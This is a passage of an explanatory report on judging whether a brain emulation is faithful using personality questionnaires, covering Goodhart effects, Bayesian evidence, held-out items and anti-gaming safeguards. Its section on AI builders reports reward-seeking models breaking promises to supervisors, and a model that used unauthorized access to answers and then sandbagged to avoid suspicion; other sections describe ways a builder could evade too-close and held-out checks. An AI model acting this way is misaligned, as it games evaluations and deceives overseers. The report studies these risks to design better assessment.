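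The models did much worse with unusual people than their average errors suggest. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a typical population. But the error was only about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have answered as if everyone were fairly open, which was a good guess for most people in this group. An assessor who tested a method of imitation only on people with common profiles could easily overestimate its accuracy.

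In the other condition, the models received only the user's five trait scores, without any posts, and had to answer the questionnaire to match. The scores helped, but only GPT-4 used them convincingly. It did best on extraversion and neuroticism, where its answers were closer than the random draws to the true scores of low, average and high scorers. Its advantage was less consistent on the other three traits. The smaller models often did well for average scorers but not for low scorers, high scorers or both.

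This is a surprisingly poor result, because anyone with the scoring key can calculate answers that add up to a target score, as in the earlier conscientiousness example. But the models received no feedback on their scores and had to turn a number, such as 4.25 for openness, into answers about being curious or liking art. An emulation would also have to produce the answers itself when someone asks the questions, so its builder could not just write out a list. Nobody has yet shown that telling a system the profile is enough to make it give matching answers for every trait and every kind of person. The studies in which models raised or lowered their scores on request do not show this either, since becoming more agreeable is easier than scoring exactly 3.6 on agreeableness.

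The age of the models is a strong reason not to rely on these failures. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models in the Facebook experiment had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues also used models well behind those available in late 2026. The newer models that Okada and colleagues tested largely reproduced the profiles of imaginary people from written descriptions.

In the work by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o's average error on the Big Five with the interviews alone was 0.67, no better than giving everybody the average score. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced it to 0.57, but still did not predict people's choices in the economic games better than the average did. Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1. Future models may therefore match questionnaires before they match behaviour.

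## Why a match is weak evidence once an emulation has been optimized to it

A language model's questionnaire answers can become more like a person's without the model getting any better at predicting what that person does. A brain emulation fitted to a recorded profile could have the same weakness, and an assessor who looked only at the scores would not notice it.

An emulation is faithful if it resembles the original person generally and not just on the questionnaire. The argument below about faithfulness is based partly on published work and partly on inference, since nobody has an emulation to test.

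1. A personality questionnaire records very little about a person compared with what a builder must get right in an emulation. This is arithmetic, based on published estimates of the size of the brain.
2. Many emulations that differ in other respects would therefore produce the same profile. This is an inference, though researchers have published similar findings about much simpler networks.
3. A builder with access to the baseline can search for an emulation that reproduces it. Linssen and Koene have published a proposal to optimize emulations for measured fidelity, but it is an inference that such a search would succeed.
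4. The search raises the pass rate of unfaithful emulations much more than that of faithful ones, most of which would have passed anyway. This is an inference from published work on what happens when people optimize a measure.
5. A pass is strong evidence only if faithful emulations pass much more often than unfaithful ones. This follows from Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability.
6. A match that somebody optimized for is therefore weak evidence, however close it is. This conclusion is only as secure as the inferences before it.

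### Adjusting, selecting and faking

An unfaithful emulation could match the baseline because the builder adjusted it, because the builder selected it from many candidates, or because the emulated person faked the answers.

The builder adjusts an emulation by changing numbers that the brain scan doesn't determine, such as how strongly one type of cell affects another. After each change, the builder gives the emulation the questionnaire and compares its scores with the baseline. Repeating this moves the five trait scores towards the baseline, but anything the questionnaire doesn't measure can stay wrong or get worse.

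A builder can get a match without adjusting any emulation, by making many candidates with different guesses for the unknown numbers and keeping one that passes. The profile used earlier has T-scores of 55, 48, 40, 52 and 60. If the traits are independent and normally distributed, about one random stranger in 32,000 would score within two points of it on all five. Candidates made from a scan of the right brain should start much closer than strangers. If their errors on each trait had a standard deviation of six points, the builder would need only about 800 candidates, on average, to find a match. An AI system with enough computing power might be able to make that many.

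The emulated person could also fake without the builder's help. An emulation with the original's memories may remember filling in the questionnaire, and it has a lot to lose if builders switch off or alter emulations that fail. If the copying process has made the person more irritable, they can still give the calm answers they remember giving. They may not think of this as lying, since someone who believes they are the same person could regard a different answer as a mistake. Few people could remember 60 answers years later, so faking from memory would probably produce only a rough match.

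### How little a profile pins down

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An item with five possible answers carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so a 60-item questionnaire carries at most:

60 × log₂ 5 ≈ 139 bits

The real figure is lower, because people favour some answers over others and answer similar items similarly. The profile contains even less information. With 12 items per trait, each raw score is a whole number from 12 to 60, which gives 49 possibilities, so five scores carry at most 5 × log₂ 49, or about 28 bits.

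Adding up the answers to get a score discards the rest of the information. There are 244,140,625 ways to answer 12 five-point items, and 19,611,175 of them, about 8%, add up to the midpoint score of 36, according to the entry *Central pentanomial coefficients* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Someone who gives the middle answer to every item scores 36, and so does someone who gives six answers worth one point and six worth five.

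A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons and up to a quadrillion synapses, the connections between them, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Settling one yes-or-no fact about each synapse could take a quadrillion bits, about seven trillion times as many as the questionnaire contains. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because human brains have a lot in common and a scan would settle many of these facts. But a questionnaire could still check only a tiny part of what the builder had to guess.

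Wrong guesses in an emulation may not show up in its answers. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that small artificial networks trained on the same task can develop different internal structures that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The starting point of the training partly determines which structure emerges.

Networks that behave alike in one situation can also behave differently in another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons with very different internal properties that behave the same in isolation but differ unpredictably in their responses to the same disturbance. By analogy, two emulations might give identical questionnaire answers under ordinary conditions but react quite differently to grief, a sleepless night or an unfamiliar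 drug. These networks are far simpler than a brain, so they make such divergence plausible but don't show how common it would be.

### Matching a questionnaire and resembling a person

Luc Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* distinguishes three things people mean by identity: fidelity to a particular person; human-likeness, which a convincing fictional character can also have; and individuality, which requires a history and stakes of one's own. Agreement on a questionnaire concerns only a narrow part of fidelity.

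On Brunet's account, fidelity also depends on who is judging and what they are allowed to do. A stranger with ten minutes may fail to notice differences that would be obvious to a spouse after a month. Brunet measures this by how well a judge can tell the copy from the original in a choice between the two:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × share of correct judgments − 1|

Indiscernibility is 1 when a judge does no better than a coin toss, 0.5 when the judge is right 75% of the time, and 0 when the judge is always right. The same emulation could therefore score close to 1 with a judge who sees only trait scores and close to 0 with the person's family.

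Brunet also argues that exact repetition is the wrong goal over long periods. People don't answer in quite the same way twice, so a good copy should have the same range of likely responses as the original in a given situation, instead of always giving the recorded one. Someone who fits an emulation to one set of recorded answers is matching it to how the person responded on a single occasion. Brunet offers a framework and a plan for experiments but no results, so an assessor can't use the paper to decide how much a questionnaire match should count.

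### What a pass does to the odds

The weight of a pass depends on how often faithful and unfaithful emulations would each produce one. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds of fidelity after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if faithful / pass rate if unfaithful)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of faithful emulations pass and only 0.1% of unfaithful ones do. The ratio is then 900, and an assessor who began with even odds should be about 99.9% confident that an emulation is faithful after it passes. Now suppose the builder fits every emulation to the baseline, so that 99% pass whether they are faithful or not. The ratio is then 1, and a pass should not change the assessor's confidence.

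The assessor usually won't know whether the builder fitted the emulation to the profile. The next table combines the fitted and unfitted cases, assuming that the builder is as likely to fit a faithful emulation as an unfaithful one.

| Chance that the builder fitted the emulation | Faithful emulations that pass | Unfaithful emulations that pass | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% |
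|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 900 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 1.1% | 83 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 10.0% | 9.1 | 90% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 49.6% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1 | 50% |

A 1% chance that the builder fitted the emulation to the recorded profile removes more than nine tenths of the evidence a match would otherwise provide. In practice the loss could be greater, because a builder has more reason to fit an emulation that would otherwise fail.

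Selection can do similar damage, depending on whether the candidates share the same faults. Suppose the builder's method either works for every candidate or for none. If it doesn't work, a single candidate has a 0.1% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the method does work, at least one candidate is almost certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If each candidate is faithful or unfaithful independently of the others, a pass still multiplies its odds of being faithful by 900. But a builder who makes thousands of guesses may rarely be right. If one candidate in 10,000 is faithful, a candidate that passes has only about an 8% chance of being faithful.

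A ratio of 900 is also too high for a match on five trait scores. If retest reliability is 0.80 and the traits are independent, someone who is average on every trait would, on retaking the questionnaire, come within two points of all five recorded scores only about 12 times as often as a random stranger would. Even without any fitting, such a match would therefore multiply the odds that the emulation is of the original person rather than a stranger by about 12. To get near 900, the assessor would have to compare many individual answers or add other tests.

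In the opening example, all five scores fell within two points of the baseline. The original person would match it this closely in about one in a thousand retests, while a builder who was fitting the emulation might do so 99% of the time. An assessor who had put the chance of fitting at only 1% should therefore raise it to about 91% after seeing the scores. The figure would be lower if the person had filled in the questionnaire just before the scan, because less would have changed in between, but a match this close is still better evidence of fitting than of fidelity.

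### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant put it more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), writing that optimizing a proxy destroys its statistical relationship to the goal. Here the goal is fidelity, and the proxy is agreement with the baseline.

A teacher who changes students' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, without affecting how much the students have learned. This has been called metric manipulation, and adjusting an emulation until its answers match the recorded profile is much the same thing.

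Selection produces what they call regressional Goodhart. In their simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise:

measure = goal + noise

Selecting the highest measurements also selects for errors that raised them. A builder who keeps the best match out of hundreds of candidate emulations will therefore tend to keep one whose answers matched the recorded profile partly by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this completely, because every imperfect measure contains some error.

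An emulated person who fakes is closer to the adversarial form they describe, in which somebody with different goals exploits the measure. Finally, they warn that a relationship observed in ordinary cases may not hold in extreme ones, such as a match closer than the original person could achieve. Among honest people, closer agreement may well go with greater similarity, but nobody has evidence about agreement that close.

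Optimizing a measure too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Fitting an emulation to an accurate baseline might not harm the person's other characteristics, in which case the only loss would be the test's value as evidence. Fitting it to an inaccurate baseline is harmful simply because the target is wrong.

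### When the original person exaggerated

In the studies pooled by Hu and Connelly, people scored on average about 0.59 standard deviations (5.9 T-score points) higher on conscientiousness as applicants. Suppose the baseline comes from a job application and the original person exaggerated by that much.

| | Conscientiousness T-score | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded baseline | 60.9 | 0 |
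| Original person, answering honestly | 55.0 | −5.9 |
| Faithful emulation, answering honestly | 55.0 | −5.9 |
| Unfaithful emulation fitted to the baseline | 60.9 | 0 |

The comparison now favours the wrong emulation. If a difference of up to two points counts as a pass, the faithful emulation fails and the fitted one passes.

Chance variation in scores makes the result less clear-cut, but a pass still counts against fidelity. Suppose the assessor allows a difference of five points and retest reliability is again 0.80. A faithful, honest emulation would pass on this trait about 40% of the time, compared with 57% if the baseline had been accurate. If the fitted emulation passes 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio of faithful to fitted is about 0.4, so a pass cuts the odds that the emulation is faithful by more than half.

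A builder could also ruin a faithful emulation this way. Seeing a gap of 5.9 points, the builder might assume the scan was faulty and raise the emulation's conscientiousness until the scores agreed. Each step would look like an improvement but would make the emulation less like the person.

The example applies only to deliberate exaggeration, because a faithful emulation would share any sincere but mistaken belief and score about 60.9 too.

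### Why faking detectors do not carry over

Faking detectors flag answers that are too flattering, but the profile an emulation is fitted to may not be flattering. In the profile used above, emotional stability is 48 and extraversion is 40. To match it, an unfaithful emulation that would naturally score 58 and 52 has to appear more anxious and less sociable than it is, so an honesty scale would, if anything, make it look modest.

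A faking detector helps the assessor only if it flags fitted emulations more often than faithful ones. A copy of an honest person's answers gets the same result as the originals, so the detector's likelihood ratio is 1, however well it works on job applicants. If the baseline is inflated, the detector may flag the copy, but it would flag the recorded answers too. The assessor would then learn about the baseline but not about how the builder achieved the match.

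Detectors could be slightly more useful against an emulated person who fakes. Someone who has forgotten their old answers may guess, and people who want to make a good impression tend to guess in a flattering direction.

### An AI builder that aims at the grader

An AI system could aim for a match on the questionnaire instead of fidelity without being malicious. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the system's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. A system trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want.

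Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

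Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

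The late version was much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only when it held that belief would have formed a very favourable impression of it. The difference in honesty also grew from the early version to the late one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues used the method on harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, before extending it to honesty. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, training made little difference.

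These experiments show that training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants, and that good test results may not reveal this. They didn't involve personality questionnaires or emulations, and the versions tested were not finished products, so they don't show that an AI system would fit an emulation to a baseline. Still, if developers had trained an AI builder partly on whether its emulations passed a questionnaire, the assessor could not assume that it was trying to make them faithful.

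Such a builder could also avoid a suspiciously close match. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A builder that reasoned the same way could aim for differences of five or six points, about what an honest retest would produce.

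### How much a brain scan leaves open

One objection is that a detailed scan leaves the builder little to adjust. The best evidence for this is *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), which models the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Without a wiring map, the model would have had well over a million numbers to estimate. The map and the assumption that cells of the same type behave alike reduced this to 734.

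The researchers then trained the model 50 times to detect motion in video clips, always with the same wiring, and got 50 different solutions. The solutions differed in how a type of cell called T4c behaved. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward movement. They did so in one group of models, but in another they responded to downward movement, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error of the models with the direction reversed was less than 0.4% higher than that of the models that matched real flies.

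The group with the correct cells had the lowest error, and across all 50 models, those with more realistic cells tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.60). The wiring map and a demanding task together narrowed down the possible models a good deal, but an assessor who saw only one model's task performance could easily have accepted a wrong model. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran similarly concludes from theory that a wiring map is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task.

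A questionnaire would constrain an emulation far less than hours of video would. Even if each of the 734 numbers could take only two values, setting them would require 734 bits, more than five times the 139 bits that a 60-item questionnaire can contain. A human emulation would probably have many more numbers left to set. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a complete map of the synapses in a human brain as currently far beyond technical and economic reach.

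More measurements would strengthen the objection. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons that takes its connection strengths from the wiring map instead of training them on a task. Recordings of living neurons help too. Lappalainen and colleagues found that knowing the preferred direction of the T4c cells was enough to pick out models that were also right about two other cell types. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that recordings from a small subset of neurons can settle which of many possible solutions is correct.

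The objection succeeds if measurements of the person's brain specify nearly everything that affects their personality, and if the assessor can confirm that the builder kept to those measurements. The builder would then have almost no way to fit the emulation to the recorded profile, so an independent match would be meaningful evidence. But most of the assessor's confidence would then come from the measurements, not the questionnaire.

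### Honest builders and ordinary modelling

Engineers can select for a matching profile without intending to. If their emulation fails the questionnaire, they will reasonably look for a fault, repair it and try again. When it passes, they will probably stop looking. Each repair may be justified, but the match still partly reflects when they decided to stop. A builder's good intentions are therefore a good reason to doubt deliberate fraud, but a weaker reason to rule out this kind of selection.

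Good intentions are enough if the builder makes every design decision without seeing how the emulation's answers compare with the baseline. The assessor also needs some reason to trust the builder other than its record on similar tests. Working notes or colleagues' testimony might provide that reason for human engineers, but the experiments on o3 suggest that it would be harder to find for an AI system.

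Fitting a model to behaviour is also normal scientific practice, and banning it would make little sense. Lappalainen and colleagues fitted their model to a task, and the correlation of 0.60 suggests that doing the task better made the model more like a real fly. Fitting an emulation to a questionnaire might similarly improve the emulation a little. If the person answered the baseline questionnaire honestly and the emulation is far too anxious, bringing its emotional stability closer to the recorded score could be an improvement.

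But to show that their model worked like a fly, the fly researchers relied mainly on comparing its predictions with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies, none of them used in training, rather than on its success at the task. Brain modellers don't always have such data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent the wiring well but have had limited testing against behaviour. Carboncopies goes further, stating that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

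This objection holds when the builder fits the emulation to one set of data and the assessor judges it by another. The questionnaire can serve either purpose, but if the builder has used it for fitting, the assessor needs something else to compare, such as held-out items, which the original person answered but the builder never saw.

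## Setting up a questionnaire comparison and reading its result

Most safeguards against a fitted match have to be in place before anyone starts building the emulation. The original person may not be available to answer more questions after the brain scan, so an assessor may have to rely on what someone recorded and kept secret beforehand.

### Recording the baseline

The person should answer the questionnaire when nothing depends on the result, because people applying for a job often describe themselves too favourably. They should also answer it more than once. If retest reliability is 0.80, a single T-score typically differs from the person's long-run average by about 4.5 points, while the average of three sittings differs by about 2.6. Repeated sittings also show how much this person's scores vary.

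The person may repeat remembered answers if the sittings are too close together, or may have changed if they are too far apart. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, chose an interval of about two weeks, though they admit that little theory supports the choice. They cite one study in which the retest correlation of single items fell from 0.70 after a day to 0.63 after four weeks, and other research that found no clear difference between two weeks and two months for broad traits. Three sittings at intervals within that range would be reasonable, with the last shortly before the scan.

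Their 423 participants completed the HEXACO twice. This 100-item questionnaire measures honesty-humility and five other traits similar to the Big Five. For each person, the researchers correlated the full set of answers from the two sittings. The median correlation was 0.66, but seven people scored 0.12 or lower and were left out of the rest of the analysis. An assessor should calculate this correlation for the original person too, because if someone's own answers barely agree when given two weeks apart, even a perfect emulation would look like a poor match.

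The file should contain every individual answer, with its date and response time, because nobody can recover the answers from the trait scores.

### Keeping answers from the builder

If the person records the baseline before anyone has chosen a builder, no builder can influence the questions or ask for an early look at the answers. The assessor can then divide the items at random within each trait and deposit one part, the held-out items, with an independent custodian, an organisation that gains nothing if the emulation passes. The builder may know the questions, especially if they come from a published questionnaire, but must not see the answers.

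The questionnaire results may not stay secret. The person may have a copy in their email, or the website that ran the questionnaire may still store the results. An AI builder with access to the person's digital records could come across either copy. Paper forms avoid some of these risks.

The custodian can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the answers. But if the file holds only five trait scores from a 60-item questionnaire, there are about 282 million possible profiles, and a computer could quickly try them all to find the one that produces the published code. The custodian can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash.

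### What held-out items can test

Held-out items help less than they seem to because items on the same trait are correlated. A builder who knows that someone is always prepared and gets chores done right away can guess that they will deny making a mess of things. An emulation fitted to the known answers will therefore get many of the held-out answers roughly right.

Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, measured how much is left to test. They took the answers to each item and removed everything that people's scores on 25 narrow traits could predict, leaving the item itself out of those scores. The standard deviation of a typical item fell from 0.82 to 0.63, so about 59% of its variance remained. Much of this remainder was noise, since it correlated at only 0.43 between sittings about two weeks apart. Multiplying the two figures gives the part that is both stable and specific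 to the item:

(0.63² / 0.82²) × 0.43 ≈ 0.25

For a typical item, other answers predict about 41% of the variance, another 25% is stable and specific to the item, and the remaining 34% changes from one sitting to the next. Only the item-specific 25% provides a new test of an emulation fitted to the other answers. These shares are rough because they combine medians from different samples. A builder who has only the broad trait scores would predict somewhat less than 41%.

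The next table shows what these shares imply for different ways of answering the held-out items. The differences are scaled so that each item has a variance of 1 among people in general. The last column compares only what remains of each answer after subtracting what the other answers predict.

| Who answers the held-out items | Average squared difference from the recorded answers | Correlation of the item-specific parts |
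|---|---|---|
| The original person, on a retest | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| A system that gives its best guess from the other answers | 0.59 | 0 |
| A system that guesses but varies its answers as much as people do | 1.18 | 0 |
| A random stranger | 2.00 | 0 |

The best-guess system comes closer to the recorded answers than the original person does, although it has never seen them, because it always gives a safe answer while the person's answers vary from one sitting to the next. If the system had to answer in whole points, its distance from the recorded answers would rise to about 0.7, roughly the same as the person's. An assessor who measured only closeness to the recorded answers could not tell the two apart.

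The safe guesses would include too few extreme answers, and a builder who corrected this would lose accuracy. Similarly, when Zhang and Ma randomly adjusted digital twins' answers to match the distribution of people's answers, the correlations on individual items consistently fell.

The correlation in the last column is therefore the better test. To calculate it, the assessor needs answers from a large group of people to work out what the other answers predict. Henry and colleagues measured the figure of 0.43 across many people on each item, whereas the assessor has one person and many items. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) showed that the two approaches give the same average once the scores are standardized both for each trait and for each person. An individual's correlation may still be well above or below that average.

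With 50 held-out items, an assessor could require a correlation of at least 0.24. About 5% of systems with no item-specific information would pass by luck, and about 93% of original people would pass on a retest. With only 20 items, keeping the rate of lucky passes at 5% would mean failing about 40% of the original people. Averaging the baseline over three sittings raises the expected correlation from 0.43 to about 0.55. The baseline's age matters less than one might expect, since the item-specific part still correlated at 0.39 after two years.

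The choice of items also matters, because people answer some more consistently than others. In the 2022 study by Henry and colleagues, the retest correlation was 0.84 for "I find it boring to discuss philosophy" but only 0.39 for an item about pretending to like someone in order to get favours. They suggest that people imagine a different "someone" each time. Concrete questions therefore make better held-out items, but many of the most stable items concern openness, so choosing only for stability would leave other traits poorly tested.

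Researchers disagree about how to separate item-specific information from broader traits. In *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations*, Allik, Henry and de Vries (2026) criticise the method of subtracting predicted scores, which Henry had used himself. Using a different method, they found nearly twice as much common variance as specific variance in scales for narrow traits. But the specific variance affected retest correlations much more, which supports using it to recognise a person even if the 25% figure is wrong.

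Holding out a whole questionnaire on another subject does not remove the problem. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models received people's Big Five answers and had to reconstruct their scores on nine other questionnaires, covering subjects such as stress and resilience. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models saw 272 people's answers to one questionnaire and then answered the items of six others. In the models' answers, correlations between scales from different questionnaires matched the human pattern about as closely as correlations within the questionnaire they had seen, so the models were doing more than copying. Reproducing correlations across a group is easier than predicting one person's answers, but a builder could use the same relationships to make informed guesses.

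### Checking for a match that is too close

The emulation in the opening example matched all five trait scores within two points, as only about one honest retest in a thousand would. To flag only more extreme cases, an assessor could treat a match as too close when all five scores are within one point of the baseline. With a retest reliability of 0.80, the difference between two T-scores for the same trait has a standard deviation of:

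10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.80)) ≈ 6.3

The chance that one trait score lands within one point of the baseline is then about 12.6%. If the traits are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.126⁵, or about 3 in 100,000.

Higher reliability makes such a match more likely, but it remains rare. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, a meta-analysis, reports average retest correlations between 0.69 and 0.76 for the five traits, while Henry and colleagues found a median of 0.88 for the HEXACO traits over two weeks. The chance of a match is about 1 in 100,000 at a reliability of 0.72 and 11 in 100,000 at 0.88. It would be higher if a bad mood, for example, shifted several traits together, because the five differences would no longer be independent.

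A cut-off of one point on every trait is arbitrary, and an emulation could exceed it on a single trait and still be suspiciously close to the baseline overall. Measuring the distance between whole profiles, as was done earlier for people imitating nurses, avoids this. With a reliability of 0.80, 90% of honest retests would be at a distance between 6.8 and 21.0 from the baseline. An emulation that differed from the baseline by two points on every trait would be at a distance of only 4.5, closer than about 99% of honest retests.

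A comparison of single sittings can also set the upper limit too high. In the earlier example, a person who was average on every trait was 15.3 away from the recorded profile, well within the honest range, and would pass. If the original person and the emulation each answered three times, and the assessor compared the averages, the honest range would narrow to between 3.9 and 12.1, and that person would fail.

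In a famous case from 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher distrusted Gregor Mendel's results on inheritance in peas because they fit Mendel's theory too well. He calculated that even if the theory was right, the chance of a closer overall fit was only 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, repeated the calculation by simulation and got 2 in 100,000.

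Fisher thought Mendel's data fit his theory too closely, and he suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". Pires and Branco instead show that an unconscious bias in how Mendel ran his experiments could explain the fit without fraud. An assessor who finds that an emulation's answers match the recorded profile too closely should likewise look for the cause before accusing the builder. Someone may have leaked the baseline, or the emulation may remember what the original person answered a week before the scan.

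A builder who knows about this check can easily defeat it. For each trait, the builder draws a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.3, adds it to the recorded score and fits the emulation to the result. The differences then look exactly like those of an honest retest, so fitted emulations pass as often as honest people do. Adding noise to individual answers takes slightly more work, because some items are much less stable than others, but researchers have published the stability of each HEXACO item. The check can therefore catch a careless builder, but passing it is no evidence that an emulation is faithful.

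### Asking people who knew the original

Friends and relatives can describe the person using the same questionnaire. According to Allik and colleagues, such descriptions typically correlate with people's own at about 0.40 or higher on the Big Five. For the HEXACO, Henry and colleagues cite a study of 2,863 pairs that found correlations from 0.46 for honesty-humility to 0.61 for emotionality.

Self-ratings and friends' ratings agree too loosely for comparing a friend's description of the original with the emulation's description of itself. Even at a correlation of 0.54, the median in that study, the difference between the two T-scores for a trait would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the person's own retest. It is better to have the same friends rate the original person before the scan and the emulation after they have spent time with it. A friend who has always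 found the person stubborn can then say whether the emulation is just as stubborn, even if the person never agreed.

Ratings by other people contain information that self-descriptions miss, according to *An other perspective on personality* (2010), which pooled studies of such ratings. In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, 291 raters described 97 people, and their ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. This held even for acquaintances who knew the person only outside work.

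The ratings can also help an assessor judge an old baseline. If several friends independently rate someone as about average in conscientiousness, but the questionnaire from their job application gives a T-score of 65, the applicant may have exaggerated. But friends are poor judges of the details that held-out items test. In the meta-analysis by Henry and colleagues, their agreement with the person on the item-specific part of an answer was only 0.10.

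Friends who miss the person may want the emulation to be genuine, and others may look for faults because they know it is an emulation. Using several raters who do not discuss their answers reduces the influence of any one rater, but not the influence of a hope they all share. The custodian should also keep the raters' answers about the original person secret, since a builder could fit an emulation to those answers.

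Behavioural tests, such as the memory and planning tasks that Linssen and Koene propose, can check much that neither questionnaires nor friends can. So can comparisons with recordings of the person's brain activity.

### Limiting repeated attempts

The builder learns something about the baseline from each reported result, even if the answers stay secret. Job applicants learn from failure similarly. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, studied 357 people who applied more than once for supervisory jobs at hotels and casinos. The 301 who had failed raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and by 0.40 to 0.60 on some traits, even though the questionnaire was forced-choice. The 56 who had passed and retook it for other reasons gave much the same profile again, with an average change of −0.02 standard deviations.

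Regression to the mean explains some of the gain among people who had failed, but probably not all of it. Their first and second scores also correlated at only 0.35, compared with 0.50 for people who had passed, even though the latter waited longer between tests. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011), a study of 32,311 applicants to a retailer, also reports substantially higher scores when people tried again after failing. More of them also answered entirely with 1s and 5s, the most extreme options.

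A builder can learn much faster than an applicant if the assessor reports exact results. Suppose the assessor reports the sum of the squared differences on 50 held-out items. A builder who controls the emulation's answers can change one of them from 1 to 2 and see what happens to the sum. If the recorded answer is x, the sum changes by:

(2 − x)² − (1 − x)² = 3 − 2x

If the assessor reports the emulation's exact score after each attempt, the builder could recover all 50 answers from 51 results by changing one item at a time. If the assessor says only whether the emulation passed, each result reveals at most one bit, so recovering every answer would usually take far more attempts. The builder could still learn enough to pass well before recovering them all.

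Statisticians face the same problem when they repeatedly check ideas against data they set aside for testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a partial solution called Thresholdout. It compares an average from the analyst's own data with the same average from the held-out data. If the gap is below a threshold that includes some random noise, the analyst gets only the average from their own data. Each larger gap uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the procedure stops returning results.

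*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses such a procedure can withstand grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so doubling the set would allow about four times as many. Fifty answers from one person are a very small set by these standards, and answers to related questions are not independent observations, so an assessor should not rely on the theoretical guarantees.

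A simpler rule is to divide the held-out items into batches before building starts and use each batch only once. A builder who changes the emulation after a failure is then tested on new items. When the batches run out, testing with held-out items ends, since nobody can ask the original person for more answers. The rule should cover every candidate the builder submits, including any later withdrawn. Otherwise the builder could submit many candidates and mention only the successful one.

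### Reading a pass or a failure

An emulation can fail the comparison because the person has really changed. *Personality Stability and Change*, a large meta-analysis, describes traits as both stable and changeable throughout life. A builder could use this to excuse any failure, so the assessor should set the date of the first test in advance, ideally right after uploading, as Linssen and Koene suggest.

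Later tests can then show whether the emulation is moving away from its own first results as well as from the baseline. A questionnaire can't show whether such a shift comes from new experiences or from a fault that gets worse as the emulation runs. Friends who have stayed in touch with it may be better able to tell.

The table applies when the baseline includes held-out items and the emulation is on its first attempt. "Access" means the builder had every recorded answer except the held-out ones.

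| Result | Builder had no access to the baseline | Builder had access |
|---|---|---|
| Trait scores match within the honest range | Evidence that the emulation resembles the person on these traits | Very little evidence, because fitting produces the same result |
| Trait scores match too closely | Possible leak, or the emulation remembers its old answers | Probable fitting, unless the emulation remembers its old answers |
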